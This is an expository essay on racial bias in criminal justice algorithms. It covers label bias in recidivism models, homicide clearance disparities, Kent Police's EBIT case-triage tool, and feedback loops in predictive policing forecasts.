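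Skeem and Lowenkamp address the objection that biased records merely predict biased arrests. They reply that criminal history predicts violence about equally well for both races, that the PCRA's other items improve the prediction, and that similar tools also predict self-reported offending. Equal predictive strength is weak evidence, because consistently unequal policing could also produce it. The self-reports are better evidence, though they don't rule out label bias.

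The violent arrests in the table are a more useful check because they are less open to police discretion. If prior arrests greatly exaggerated Black offenders' past conduct, Black offenders should have had fewer violent arrests than White offenders in the same category, but they had slightly more. There is therefore no sign that the PCRA overstated Black offenders' risk of violence, although differences in poverty or neighborhood could be hiding an error in the records. The result may not extend to state courts, where defendants more often have convictions for violence, or to tools that rely more on arrest counts.

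### When including race corrects a record

If the same number of prior arrests reflects different amounts of offending in different groups, a model that includes group membership can adjust for the difference. Suppose that people who have committed 20 offenses have a 40% chance of committing another, whatever their race, but that this history typically produces six arrests for a Black person and three for a White person. A model without race will give the person with six arrests a higher score. A model with race can treat six arrests for a Black person as equivalent to three for a White person, and give both a 40% chance. Fitting a separate model for each group has the same effect.

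This works only if the label is accurate. If the model trains on rearrest, and police catch 60% of Black reoffenders and 30% of White reoffenders, a model that includes race will estimate risks of 24% and 12% for these two people. Including race corrects the bias in the feature, but the estimates still reflect the error in the label. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* calls feature bias easy to address statistically, but only when there is no label bias.

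The case for including race is strongest when the label is violent arrest. In *Using Algorithms to Address Trade-Offs Inherent in Predicting Recidivism*, Skeem and Lowenkamp predicted violent arrest among 67,784 people under federal supervision. They compared including race in the model, omitting it, and removing its influence from the other inputs. All three approaches were about equally accurate overall, but including race could produce the best calibration and the smallest imbalance in error rates.

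Including race in a model can raise the scores of minority groups. Route Fifty's *Criminal justice algorithms* (2022) reports that PATTERN, a Justice Department tool for scoring federal prisoners, underpredicted violent recidivism by 4 to 5% for Black men. It also underpredicted general recidivism for Native American men by 12 to 15% relative to White prisoners. Correcting these errors would raise both groups' scores. If some of the recorded recidivism reflects heavier policing, the higher scores would be wrong.

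The same reasoning applies to sex, with less controversy. New America's *Designing Equitable Algorithms for Criminal Justice Reform* notes that women in Broward County are less likely to be rearrested than men with similar characteristics, so a model that scores them the same way as men can overestimate their risk.

Making predictions statistically independent of race is a stricter alternative to deleting race from the inputs. Aliverti, Lum and colleagues acknowledge in *Removing the influence of a group variable in high-dimensional predictive modelling* (2018) that this could underestimate some people's chance of rearrest. They think it may still be ethically appealing because nobody knows how much of the racial difference in rearrest comes from enforcement rather than crime.

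### Why adding neighborhood can make a model worse

Neighborhood raises a similar problem. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that an extra input can improve a model's predictions of arrest while making its predictions of crime worse. Analysts run this risk when they give a model every available input, as they often do, expecting the unhelpful ones to have no effect.

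Their model has five variables. Z is the level of police enforcement in a person's neighborhood, B₀ and B₁ are the person's past and future criminal behavior, and A₀ and A₁ are past and future arrests. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel's 2023 preprint gives the equations:

B₀ = βZ + noise  B₁ = βZ + noise

A₀ = αZ + γB₀ + noise  A₁ = αZ + γB₁ + noise

Here α is the effect of enforcement on arrests for the same behavior, γ is the effect of behavior on arrests, β is the link between neighborhood and behavior, and δ is how closely the noise in a person's past behavior matches the noise in their future behavior. Every variable has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The team set α, γ and δ to 0.4 and tried different values of β.

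An analyst can see arrests and neighborhood but not behavior. The "simple" model predicts future arrests from past arrests, and the "complex" model also uses neighborhood. Working through the equations with β at zero, so that neighborhood has no connection with behavior, gives these typical errors:

| | Error in predicting arrest | Error in predicting behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing the average for everyone | 1.00 | 1.00 |
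| Simple model | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Complex model | 0.91 | 1.07 |

Of the three models, the complex one is the best at predicting arrest and the worst at predicting behavior. Its weight on neighborhood is +0.37 because heavier enforcement leads to more arrests, but the best weight for predicting behavior would be −0.08.

The two people with three arrests each show why the right weight is negative. The one in the heavily policed neighborhood has committed about 10 offenses and the other about 20, so the first is probably less likely to offend in future. Past behavior is only a rough guide, so suppose the gap narrows and the first goes on to commit four offenses and the second five. At arrest rates of 30% and 15%, the first can expect 1.2 arrests and the second 0.75. A model given their neighborhoods will correctly predict more arrests for the first person, but anyone who reads its score as a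 risk of crime will rank the two in the wrong order. A model that uses only arrest counts will rate them equally, which is closer to the truth.

The general theorem covers any true outcome Y and proxy Y′. X stands for the inputs that the model will use in any case, and Z for the one that an analyst might add. The two predictions are

Ŷ(X) = E[Y′ | X]  and  Ŷ(X,Z) = E[Y′ | X, Z]

where E[Y′ | X] means the average of Y′ among people with the same X. The theorem is:

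If E[Cov(Ŷ(X,Z), Y | X)] ≤ 0, then E[(Ŷ(X) − Y)²] ≤ E[(Ŷ(X,Z) − Y)²]

Cov, or covariance, is positive when two quantities tend to rise together and negative when one tends to fall as the other rises. If, among people who are alike on X, those with higher complex predictions do not tend to have more of the true outcome, then leaving Z out predicts the true outcome at least as well. When the complex prediction changes linearly with Z, a simpler test is whether Z, among people alike on X, is related to the proxy in one direction and to the true outcome in the other. If it is, Z should be left out.

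The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the linear case, adding Z also makes predictions worse when its weight has the right sign but is more than twice the correct size, because overcorrecting by that much produces a larger error than leaving Z out. In the team's model, the simple version therefore predicts behavior better until β reaches about 0.38. Neighborhood can be related to crime and still make predictions of behavior less accurate.

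Adding inputs to a model generally helps if the proxy it predicts differs from the truth only by random error unrelated to those inputs. Arrests do not meet this condition because the chance of arrest depends on the neighborhood.

### A test with simulated offenses

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues then used records of 25,918 felony cases from a large US county between 2013 and 2019, limited to Black and non-Hispanic White people. A simple model used age and number of prior arrests, and a complex model added whether the arrest took place in a "high policing" area, meaning a police district with disproportionately many arrests. Both models were trained on real rearrests.

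The team simulated the true offenses by giving each person a chance of offending according to this formula:

P(offense) = 1 / (1 + e^−(−1 − age/100 + prior arrests/2 + ρZ))

Z is 1 in a high-policing area and 0 elsewhere. The number ρ sets how neighborhood relates to offending among people of the same age with the same number of arrests. It is unrelated to the ρ in Knox and colleagues' work on police stops. For a 30-year-old with two prior arrests, the chance of offending is 43% outside a high-policing area. Inside one, it is 21% if ρ is −1 and 67% if ρ is +1.

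The simple model predicted the simulated offenses better when ρ was negative, and the complex model did better when ρ was sufficiently positive. The theoretical result can therefore matter with realistic ages and arrest records. The simulation does not show which value of ρ is correct, because the team chose the values. The correct value cannot be inferred from real rearrests either, since they reflect both behavior and policing.

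Either sign of ρ is plausible. It would be negative if districts have many arrests mainly because they have many police. The team cites research in Seattle, where the concentration of police in certain places led to higher arrest rates for Black people delivering drugs than for White people doing the same. But a district can also have many arrests because it has more crime, and the definition of "high policing" doesn't separate these two causes. For shootings and robberies, a positive ρ seems quite possible. The best inputs may therefore differ between models of drug offending and models of violence.

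The team's medical example is more direct evidence that extra inputs can do harm, because its data include a measure of the true outcome. Health systems often choose patients for extra care by predicting their medical spending, a proxy for how ill they will be. A model with 128 inputs on current health picked out more patients with serious needs, and more Black patients, than one with 150 inputs that also covered demographics and past spending. The data were synthetic but designed to match the patterns in real patient records.

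Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard (2024), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes*, argue that omitting neighborhood is not the best solution even in the team's own model of crime. The simple model, which omits it, still makes errors that vary with local policing because it treats arrest counts as an accurate measure of behavior. They propose keeping neighborhood and estimating both the unknown behavior and the process that turns behavior into arrests. In simulations, this approach predicted behavior better than both the simple and complex models at every value of β, and almost as well as a model trained on the behavior itself.

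Their method had a large advantage, however, because they supplied it with nearly correct values for β and γ. When they gave it the wrong β, its errors again varied with neighborhood. In their diabetes example, blood tests can show how many people with the disease are undiagnosed. Mikhaeil and colleagues accept that nothing comparable exists for crime, so an analyst would have to try a range of values for β and see how much the predictions change. Excluding arrests for minor offenses from the count would remove some of the guesswork, but the chance of arrest for serious offenses also varies from place to place.

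## Models that predict whether a case will be solved

A case triage tool predicts whether police will solve an open investigation, so differences in how often police make arrests are part of what it should predict, whereas in a model of reoffending they are a source of error. The triage tool's label, whether a past case was solved, is therefore closer to what the user wants to know. But the label also depends on police work, so a case may be unsolved because it was hopeless from the start or because the detective hardly tried.

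### Two theories of unsolved homicides

Most research on which cases get solved concerns American homicides. *Homicides involving Black victims are less likely to be cleared* (Campedelli, 2024) cites a Washington Post investigation of about 50,000 homicides in large cities from 2007 to 2017. Police made an arrest in 63% of cases with a White victim, 48% with a Latino victim and 46% with a Black victim. Researchers have two main theories about why such gaps exist.

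In 1976, the sociologist Donald Black proposed what criminologists call the discretionary perspective. He treated law as a quantity that people receive more or less of, depending on their social position. Applied to homicide, his theory predicts that police work harder when the victim was White, wealthy or employed, and less hard when the victim had a criminal record or died in a poor neighborhood.

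The other theory, the solvability perspective, comes from Wolfgang (1958) and from Gottfredson and Hindelang (1979). They argued that homicide is so serious that police do their best in every case, whoever the victim was, but that some cases are harder to solve. A stabbing brings the killer into contact with the victim and leaves more evidence than a shooting. Evidence survives better indoors, where the victim is also more likely to have known the killer. Litwin later added that departments want to solve every case because the public judges them by their clearance rates. But that incentive could also lead a department to concentrate on the easy cases.

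The evidence for the solvability perspective is more consistent than the evidence for Black's theory. Studies repeatedly find that police solve shootings less often than stabbings, and killings committed during another felony less often than other killings. Some studies find a gap in solve rates by the victim's race, and others find none. Black's theory also predicts that police will put less effort into cases with female victims, but several studies found that police solved those cases more often.

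The two theories are hard to test separately because race is related to the circumstances of the killing. Campedelli cites an estimate that Black Americans are killed with guns at 12 times the rate of White Americans. Police would therefore solve a smaller share of killings of Black people even if every detective worked equally hard on every case. Keel and colleagues suggested another explanation in 2009, which is that people in minority neighborhoods trust the police less and so help them less.

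### A matched comparison of homicides

Campedelli tried to isolate the effect of the victim's race using two national datasets for 1991 to 2020. One, from the nonprofit Murder Accountability Project, covers 522,278 victims. The other, from the FBI's incident reporting system (NIBRS), covers 98,677.

The main method was exact matching, which compares Black victims only with non-Black victims who match them on a set of variables, including the victim's sex and age group, the numbers of victims and offenders, the decade, the state, the type of police agency, and whether the agency had another homicide that month. For example, a Black man in his late twenties killed by one offender in Ohio in the 2000s would be matched with non-Black men of that age killed in the same state and decade, if the other variables also matched. A regression then adjusted for other differences, such as the weapon and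 the circumstances of the killing.

Cases with Black victims were 3.4 to 4.8% less likely to be cleared, depending on the data and method. These figures are probably percentage points, since the method measures differences in probability. The gap was slightly larger for men and grew moderately over the three decades. It is much smaller than the unadjusted 17-point gap between White and Black victims in the Washington Post data, though that data covers only large cities.

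The estimate has several limits:

- Matching on state and type of agency does not match on city. A killing in Detroit could be compared with one elsewhere in Michigan, and in that state the chance of arrest for assault depends heavily on place. The NIBRS analysis adjusts for the size of the community, but not for the individual department.
- Some of the variables may themselves depend on whether police solved the case. Detectives often learn the number of offenders or the motive only by finding out who did it.
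- The comparison group includes most Hispanic victims, because the data rarely record ethnicity reliably. In the Washington Post figures, police solved killings of Latino victims almost as rarely as killings of Black victims, so the gap between Black and non-Hispanic White victims may be larger.
- The Murder Accountability Project data do not state whether police solved a case. Campedelli treats a case as solved if the file gives the offender's sex, which police sometimes know without having caught anyone. NIBRS records clearance directly, but many agencies did not report to it.

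Campedelli calculates that an unmeasured factor would need a very large effect to overturn the result, and reports that adding neighborhood income and similar data to the Washington Post cases changed the result little. But witness cooperation could have an effect that large, and neither dataset measures it. The study is good evidence that a gap remains among cases with similar recorded details, but it can't show whether detectives' effort is the cause.

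### A test of detectives in Chicago

Rizzotti, in *Racial Discrimination against Crime Victims*, looks for signs of detectives' effort in what happens after police solve a case. In Chicago, detectives who want felony charges must persuade a prosecutor that they have enough evidence. If the prosecutor refuses, police can still count the case as cleared "by exceptional means". Rizzotti assumes that a detective gathers evidence until the case seems strong enough, then submits it. If detectives apply the same standard to every victim, then among cases closed after the same number of days, prosecutors should accept the same share whatever the victim's race.

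Using Chicago police data on 704,211 victims of violent crime since 2000, Rizzotti found that prosecutors were 7.8 percentage points less likely to accept a solved homicide if the victim was Black rather than White. The percentages in the paper imply acceptance rates of about 77% for Black victims and 85% for White victims. For Hispanic homicide victims, the gap was 3.9 points. In non-fatal violent crimes, acceptance was 2.2 points lower for Black victims than for White victims, but about 2 points higher for Hispanic victims.

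The gap did not shrink as detectives gained experience, though it should have if they had simply misjudged how much evidence prosecutors wanted. Black detectives showed a smaller gap, statistically indistinguishable from zero, when the victim was Black. Rizzotti concludes that racial animus causes the gap.

This test comes closer to measuring effort than a comparison of clearance rates does, because its result depends on how strong the case was when the detective stopped. But the same pattern would appear if prosecutors demanded stronger evidence when the victim was Black. The test also assumes that detectives submit a case as soon as it reaches their standard. Evidence can arrive all at once, as when a suspect confesses, and make a case much stronger than the detective required. If that happened more often in cases with White victims, prosecutors would accept more of those cases even if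 detectives applied the same standard to everyone. Because the test covers only solved cases, it can't show whether detectives give up sooner when the victim is Black.

The study also shows a weakness in clearance as a label. Rizzotti reports that only 70% of homicides and 50% of non-fatal violent crimes that Chicago police consider solved reach prosecution. A model trained on clearance would count a case as solved even if the prosecutor rejected it, and this would happen more often for homicides with Black victims.

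### Why feature importance cannot separate effort from difficulty

Campedelli (2022), in *Explainable Machine Learning for Predicting Homicide Clearance in the United States*, trained models to predict which homicides police would solve. XGBoost was the most accurate of nine methods nationally. Like the New York bail model, it combines many small decision trees. A technique called SHAP split each prediction into contributions from each feature, which add up to the difference between that prediction and the average. The circumstances of the killing, the weapon, the victim's sex and race, and the numbers of offenders and victims were all useful for prediction.

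The result does not support Black's theory, even though victim race was among the useful features. Two hypothetical cities illustrate why. Each has 100 homicides with White victims and 100 with Black victims, and the model's only input is the victim's race.

| | First city | Second city |
|---|---|---|
| Unrecorded difference when the victim is Black | Fewer witnesses | Fewer detectives |
| Solved, White victims | 70 | 70 |
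| Solved, Black victims | 50 | 50 |
| Average prediction | 60% | 60% |
| Contribution of race, White victims | +10 points | +10 points |
| Contribution of race, Black victims | −10 points | −10 points |

The two models are identical, but only the second city could close the gap by assigning its detectives evenly. Removing race from the model would not reveal the cause of the gap. Recording how many hours detectives worked would help a little, but they may spend the most hours on the hardest cases, which would make extra effort appear to reduce the chance of solving a case. To measure the effect of effort, a department would have to vary it among similar cases, ideally at random.

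If either city assigned detectives only to cases with a predicted chance of being solved above 60%, it would stop investigating killings of Black people. In the second city, those cases would have low scores because police had neglected similar cases in the past, and the city would be using the scores to justify more neglect.

How much harm this causes depends on whether detectives' work changes the outcome. *Solving burglary offences* (Olphin, Bandyopadhyay and Banerjee, 2019) describes research by the RAND Corporation in the 1970s. About 22% of solved cases involved an arrest at the scene, and in about 44% someone identified the offender when reporting the crime. Routine steps, such as showing witnesses photographs of known offenders, solved the other 34%. These findings suggested that circumstances matter far more than detective work, though the study had a small sample and a low response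 rate.

Eck (1983) tested three hypotheses about what determines whether burglaries and robberies are solved. The first was that the circumstances of the case decide the outcome, and the second was that investigative effort does. The third, which he called the triage hypothesis, was that some cases need little work to solve, some can't be solved at a reasonable cost, and some have leads but need work. His results supported the third, because both the information from the initial investigation and the detectives' later actions predicted an arrest. If he was right, a triage tool can save a great deal of time on hopeless cases, but it does harm when it classifies a case that needs work as hopeless.

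### EBIT, a triage tool in Kent

*The Evidence-Based Investigative Tool (EBIT)* (McFadzien, Pughsley and colleagues, 2020) describes a triage tool that Kent Police, a force in southeast England, built for minor assaults and public order offenses, such as threatening behavior. Pughsley was the force's chief constable. Recorded offenses of these kinds had doubled in England and Wales in five years, mainly because of new recording rules, while the number solved had barely changed.

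The team took 1,004 cases from 2016, of which police had solved 482. "Solved" means that someone received a charge, a caution, a penalty notice or a community resolution, an informal settlement. Experienced detectives read the files and ignored anything police had learned after the preliminary investigation, since the tool would not have that information. Logistic regression then produced this formula:

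L = −6.758 + 2.387 (victim supports prosecution) + 0.380 (cooperative witness) + 3.464 (named suspect) + 0.629 (linked cases) + 1.606 (reported within 28 days) + 0.676 (CCTV) + 1.413 (police evidence) + 1.904 (forensic evidence)

Score = 1 / (1 + e^−L)

Each factor counts as 1 if present and 0 if absent. Control room staff answer eight questions, and the software sends a case for investigation if the score reaches 0.5. The last column of the table adjusts the scores for how the team chose its training cases.

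| Case | L | Score | Estimated chance of being solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt report and nothing else | −5.15 | 0.01 | Under 1% |
| Prompt report, named suspect, victim support | 0.70 | 0.67 | 22% |
| The same, plus CCTV and a witness | 1.75 | 0.85 | 45% |
| Prompt report and named suspect, no victim support | −1.69 | 0.16 | 3% |
| Named suspect and victim support, reported after 28 days | −0.91 | 0.29 | 5% |

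The adjustment is necessary because almost half of the training cases were solved, compared with about 12% of eligible cases in Kent that year. The team sampled 482 of 2,804 solved cases, or about one in six, but only 522 of 21,210 unsolved cases, or about one in 41. Solved cases were therefore about seven times as likely to be in the sample, so the model's odds of success are about seven times too high. A score of 0.67 means odds of 2 to 1. Dividing by 7 gives odds of 2 to 7, or a 22% chance. By the same calculation, the 0.5 threshold means a chance of about one in eight.

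### Results in testing and in use

The team tested the formula on another 931 cases from 2016, which police had investigated without it.

| | Police solved the case | Police did not solve it |
|---|---|---|
| EBIT would investigate | 113 | 176 |
| EBIT would not automatically investigate | 26 | 616 |

EBIT selected 31% of the 931 cases. Police had solved 39% of the selected cases, compared with 15% of the whole sample. EBIT did not select 26 of the 139 solved cases, or 19%, so solving them would have depended on a person overruling the score. The paper's abstract gives a false negative figure of 3%, which is those 26 cases as a share of all 931.

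Earlier triage research had the same problem. Olphin and colleagues note that a burglary model Eck tested in 1979 was right in 85% of cases but wrongly filed 6%. In a force that solves 11% of its burglaries, wrongly filing 6% of all burglaries would more than halve the number solved.

EBIT went into use across Kent in January 2018, and staff applied it 7,947 times in six months. It sent 3,427 cases (43%) for investigation. Police solved 175 of these (5%), far below the 39% in the test. Even among cases scoring above 0.9, police solved only a little more than 10%, although the adjusted formula would predict over 50%.

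McFadzien and colleagues do not explain the drop. Changes in crime recording may have added weak cases after 2016, and control-room staff may answer the questions more generously than detectives reading old files. The 2016 sample may also have included cases that an officer had solved on the spot, which would not need triage. The scores were still useful for ranking cases. Among those sent for investigation, police solved the highest-scoring quarter 2.7 times as often as the lowest-scoring quarter. But the scores are not reliable as probabilities, even after the adjustment for sampling.

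### Factors that depend on effort or trust

EBIT does not use race, and its questions are about evidence rather than what kind of person the victim is. But the answers can still depend on how police have behaved, in the case and in the past.

| Factor | Effect on the odds | How police can affect it |
|---|---|---|
| Named suspect | × 32 | People must be willing to give a name, and an officer must ask |
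| Victim supports prosecution | × 11 | Depends partly on trust in police and on how the first officer treats the victim |
| Forensic evidence | × 6.7 | Someone must request an examination |
| Reported within 28 days | × 5 | People who distrust police may delay |
| Police evidence | × 4.1 | An officer must have seen something relevant |
| CCTV | × 2 | Someone must find and keep the footage |
| Linked cases | × 1.9 | Police must notice the connection |
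| Cooperative witness | × 1.5 | An officer must find the witness, who must be willing to talk |

Three of the factors depend heavily on what the first officer does. If the officer doesn't look for cameras, knock on doors or request a forensic examination, the case gets a lower score and may not be investigated further. Olphin and colleagues cite research showing that some police areas use forensic techniques more than others, so the same assault could be rated solvable in one area but not in another.

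The victim's support has an especially large effect. Without it, a case with a named suspect, a prompt report, CCTV, a cooperative witness and a link to other cases scores 0.499, just below the threshold. Only police or forensic evidence can then raise the score above the threshold.

Suppose 100 Black and 100 White people report assaults promptly and name a suspect, but 60 of the Black victims and 80 of the White victims support prosecution. If there is no other evidence, EBIT sends only those 60 and 80 cases for investigation. The rule treats everyone alike but produces a racial disparity. It is harder to call this discrimination, because a victim's refusal does make a conviction less likely. But if some victims refuse because police let them down before, closing their cases gives them another reason to refuse next time.

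These percentages are invented, but the concern is realistic. Kent Police acknowledges that some Black communities in the county have less trust and confidence in the police. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues, 2026) includes an information sheet on EBIT that identifies the same danger and notes that past decisions about how much effort to put into investigations may have been biased. In that study, three of the five groups of police, academics and community representatives who discussed such tools rated them an unacceptable risk.

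### Cases that nobody investigates

Closing a low-scoring case also removes the best chance of learning that the score was wrong. As with bail, the result is selective labels, and retraining can make the error worse:

1. EBIT gives a case a low score, and police close it.
2. The file records the case as unsolved.
3. An analyst later retrains the model on files that include this case.
4. The model treats the outcome as evidence that such cases can't be solved, and gives the next one an even lower score.

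In the 2016 test sample, officers were still free to pursue low-scoring cases, and they solved 26 of the 642 (4%). In its first six months of use, EBIT scored 4,520 cases below the threshold. At a 4% success rate, about 180 of them would have been solvable, roughly as many as police solved among all the cases EBIT selected. If low-scoring cases had become harder to solve to the same extent as high-scoring ones, the number would be closer to 25. The live data can't show which estimate is more accurate, because police did not fully investigate most of these cases.

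McFadzien and colleagues report that police solved a small number of low-scoring cases, mostly after CCTV footage or a suspect's name emerged later. This shows that some closed cases were solvable, but not how many others police would have solved if they had looked for footage. Kent Police could estimate that number by investigating a small random sample of low-scoring cases.

### Neglect of victims as a separate harm

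Most concern about race and predictive models is for people whom police stop, arrest or jail without good reason, but a triage tool can also harm people by leaving them without help. The victim of an unsolved assault may have to live near the attacker, who has little reason to stop. Campedelli (2024) notes that unsolved homicides can also lead to retaliation and make people less willing to cooperate with police.

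The usual checks for overpolicing can miss this harm or even make it look like progress. If police abandon more investigations of assaults on Black people, and most of the attackers are also Black, fewer Black people will be arrested. An auditor who looked only at the racial gap in arrests would see an improvement. For a triage tool, the more relevant measure is the false negative rate by race of victim, meaning the share of solvable cases in each group that the tool would close. Calculating this rate requires outcomes for low-scoring cases, but a department stops collecting those outcomes once it closes the cases.

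Where police both stop too many people and solve too few assaults, making fewer stops would not by itself solve any more assaults.

### Safeguards and current use

Kent took several steps to limit these harms. EBIT excludes domestic abuse, hate crimes and more serious assaults. The team also left out two factors that helped predict the outcome, whether the victim had been drinking and who reported the crime, because it considered them unfair grounds for treating victims differently. For low-scoring cases, the software displays further questions, such as whether the victim has suffered other crimes recently or the suspect has a criminal history. Certain answers send the case to a supervisor, who can order an investigation regardless of the score.

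These safeguards have gaps. The exclusion does not apply if an officer fails to recognize a racist attack as a hate crime. Only certain answers trigger a supervisor's review, and some do so only when paired with another. Review can also become a formality. A June 2026 study of AI in criminal justice in England and Wales, led by Northumbria University, found that human oversight "often exists in name only", though this finding was not specific to EBIT.

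Kent could not investigate every case thoroughly. Without a tool like EBIT, individual officers decide which cases to drop, and their reasons may vary from one officer to the next or depend on the victim's race. McFadzien and colleagues argue that a uniform set of questions removes much of that variation. Another advantage is that a written formula is easier to audit than an officer's judgment.

But no one appears to have published an audit of EBIT by race. The EBIT paper reports no results by ethnicity, and the team did not collect data on it. It is therefore unknown whether EBIT closes cases with Black victims more often than other cases, or more or less often than officers did before.

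EBIT is probably still in use. Jorgensen and colleagues list it as a deployed tool. Statewatch's *England and Wales* (August 2026) reports that police are using a system to predict "investigative success for minor, non-domestic assault and public order offences". Zilka, Sargeant and Weller's *Transparency, Governance and Regulation of Algorithmic Tools* (2022) describes EBIT in the same words, but Statewatch names neither the tool nor the force. Kent Police now plans to record ethnicity more accurately in all cases, which would make it easier to compare EBIT's decisions by race.

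## Patrol forecasts and the loop between prediction and recorded crime

When a triage tool closes a case, police stop collecting evidence about it. A patrol forecast can instead add to police records by sending officers to places where they may find offenses that would otherwise go unrecorded. Using those new records in the next forecast can create a feedback loop.

### From past incidents to the next day's patrols

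Forecasts of where crime will happen usually run in a daily cycle:

1. The police department supplies past incidents, each with a type, place and time.
2. Software divides the map into small cells and estimates how many incidents to expect in each.
3. It ranks the cells and marks the highest ones.
4. Officers patrol the marked cells when they aren't answering calls.
5. Victims' reports and anything the officers find go into the database, and the cycle starts again.

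PredPol, one of the best-known commercial systems, adapted its method for the second step from research on earthquakes, in which one shock raises the chance of aftershocks. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, give the formula for one cell:

λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here λ(t) is the expected number of incidents on day t, μ is the cell's usual rate, and tᵢ is the date of each past incident. θ is the average number of further incidents that each incident triggers, and ω sets how fast the effect fades. Suppose μ is 0.05, θ is 0.3 and ω is 0.1. A cell with one incident yesterday and another 20 days ago has about 0.08 expected incidents a day, compared with 0.05 for a similar cell with no recent incidents.

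The formula counts only recorded incidents, so an unreported burglary adds nothing to the forecast. If the department includes drug offenses, a drug arrest by a patrolling officer adds as much as a burglary that a resident reported.

### Drug records in Oakland

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, tested this method on drug arrest records, which depend heavily on where officers look. They first estimated where drug users live in Oakland, California, by combining a synthetic population that matched the city's demographics with a national health survey. Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city, but drug arrests in 2010 were concentrated in West Oakland and around International Boulevard, two areas whose residents are mostly non-White and poor. These neighborhoods had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them.

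Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011. It would have directed patrols at Black residents about twice as often as at White residents, although estimated drug use was similar. The skew was already in the records, so this result involves no feedback. To study feedback, they assumed that officers would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them and added those extra crimes to the data for later forecasts. The predicted crime rate in the targeted cells then kept rising further above the rate elsewhere.

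The simulation shows that the algorithm reproduces a skew in its data and that the skew grows if patrols add records, but it does not show that this happened in any city. The Markup (2021), a news outlet that has investigated PredPol, notes that the study did not involve actual predictions. *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) notes that PredPol says it uses no drug offenses, traffic citations or arrests. The 20% increase was also an assumption.

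HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016), a human rights research group's reply to critics, argues that the type of record does not matter because victims' reports also vary from one neighborhood to another. Reporting does vary, but uneven reporting can distort a forecast without creating a loop. HRDAG also says that about 65% of the drug incidents involved possession, which makes users' homes a reasonable guide to where the offenses occur. Drug dealing may be concentrated on certain streets, but it is unlikely to explain most of a 200-fold gap.

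### Records from periods of unlawful policing

In *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions*, Richardson, Schultz and Crawford (2019) identified 13 American jurisdictions that used or developed predictive tools around the time that investigators or courts documented corrupt, racially biased or otherwise illegal policing. In nine of them, data from the period of misconduct was available to the predictive system. For the other four, the public evidence was inconclusive. The paper describes three cases in detail.

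| Place | Documented misconduct | Predictive system | Evidence that the system used the affected records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago | Unlawful stops, disproportionately of Black residents | Strategic Subject List, which scores people | Strong, because the inputs include arrests |
| New Orleans | Unlawful stops, searches and arrests | Palantir software, from 2012 | Officials' slides list police reports and field interview cards as sources |
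| Maricopa County, Arizona | Unconstitutional stops of Latino drivers by the sheriff's office | PredPol in the city of Mesa, from 2016 | Mesa and the sheriff share data, but nobody has confirmed that PredPol received the sheriff's records |

The study establishes that the misconduct and the predictive systems overlapped. Richardson and colleagues inferred the effect on predictions, since they had no access to the models and tested none of their output. Their argument about New Orleans rests partly on the system having identified mostly young Black men, the same group that police had targeted, as victims and perpetrators of violence. But young Black men are also overrepresented among homicide victims, and the researchers accept that there may be other explanations.

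The Chicago case includes some evidence that a prediction can change what police record. A RAND evaluation of an early version of the list found that, in the following year, people on it were 50% more likely than similar people to have a contact card, the form officers fill out after a street stop. According to Richardson and colleagues, the evaluation also found that being on the list affected arrests, though it did not reduce gun violence. Because arrests count toward the score, this could have created a loop in which being on the list affected a person's later score.

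### Two districts and an urn

Ensign and colleagues used a much simpler model to work out when a loop must occur. In it, one officer covers two districts, and an urn holds red balls for district A and black balls for district B. Each day, the officer draws a ball, goes to the matching district and returns the ball to the urn. If the officer discovers a crime there, the officer also adds a new ball of the same color.

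Suppose the districts have equal crime, so that a visit to either has a 10% chance of uncovering an offense. The urn starts with six red balls and four black ones because police recorded more crime in A in the past. The next new ball has a 60% chance of being red, which would make the red share 7/11, and a 40% chance of being black, which would make it 6/11. The average is

0.6 × 7/11 + 0.4 × 6/11 = 0.6

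The expected share stays at 60% no matter how many balls are added, so on average the records never correct the initial imbalance. If the officer instead chose districts by flipping a fair coin, he or she would eventually learn that crime was equal in both.

Individual runs do drift, and A's final share of patrols follows a beta distribution, a standard distribution for proportions, with the starting numbers 6 and 4 as its parameters. About nine runs in ten end with A receiving between 35% and 83% of patrols, and in about a quarter of runs B receives the majority. A longer history makes the original imbalance harder to escape. With 600 red and 400 black balls at the start, about 95% of runs end with A receiving between 57% and 63% of patrols.

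If one district has even slightly more crime, its share of the balls tends toward 100%. Suppose visits uncover a crime 10% of the time in A and 11% of the time in B. B's balls then multiply slightly faster than A's, and nothing in the model offsets the difference, so B's share keeps growing even though it started with fewer balls.

This can take a very long time. If the rates are 10% in A and 11% in B, B's total must grow about 2,000-fold for the ratio of B's balls to A's to double. The ratio changes faster when the rates differ more. Ensign and colleagues also ran the urn with estimated drug-use rates for the two Oakland areas with the most recorded incidents, and let old records expire. The busier area should have received 56.7% of patrols, but it was receiving nearly all of them within 1,000 simulated days.

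Whether that result is bad depends on the goal. Ensign and colleagues assume that a district with 55% of the crime should get 55% of the patrols. A police chief who wanted one officer to find as many offenses as possible would send that officer to the busier district every day, but the records would still misrepresent how much crime the other district has.

### How victims' reports weaken the loop

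Victims report crimes whether or not a patrol is nearby. The next table applies Ensign and colleagues' formula for the long-run result when the urn includes both victims' reports and crimes that patrols discover. The table assumes that victims' reports accurately reflect how much crime each district has.

| Crime rates in the two districts | Busier district's share of crime | Its share of patrols, discovered crime only | Its share of patrols, half the weight on reports | Its share of patrols, 94% of the weight on reports |
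|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 11% | 52.4% | 100% | 53.6% | 52.5% |
| 10% and 20% | 66.7% | 100% | 73.2% | 67.1% |

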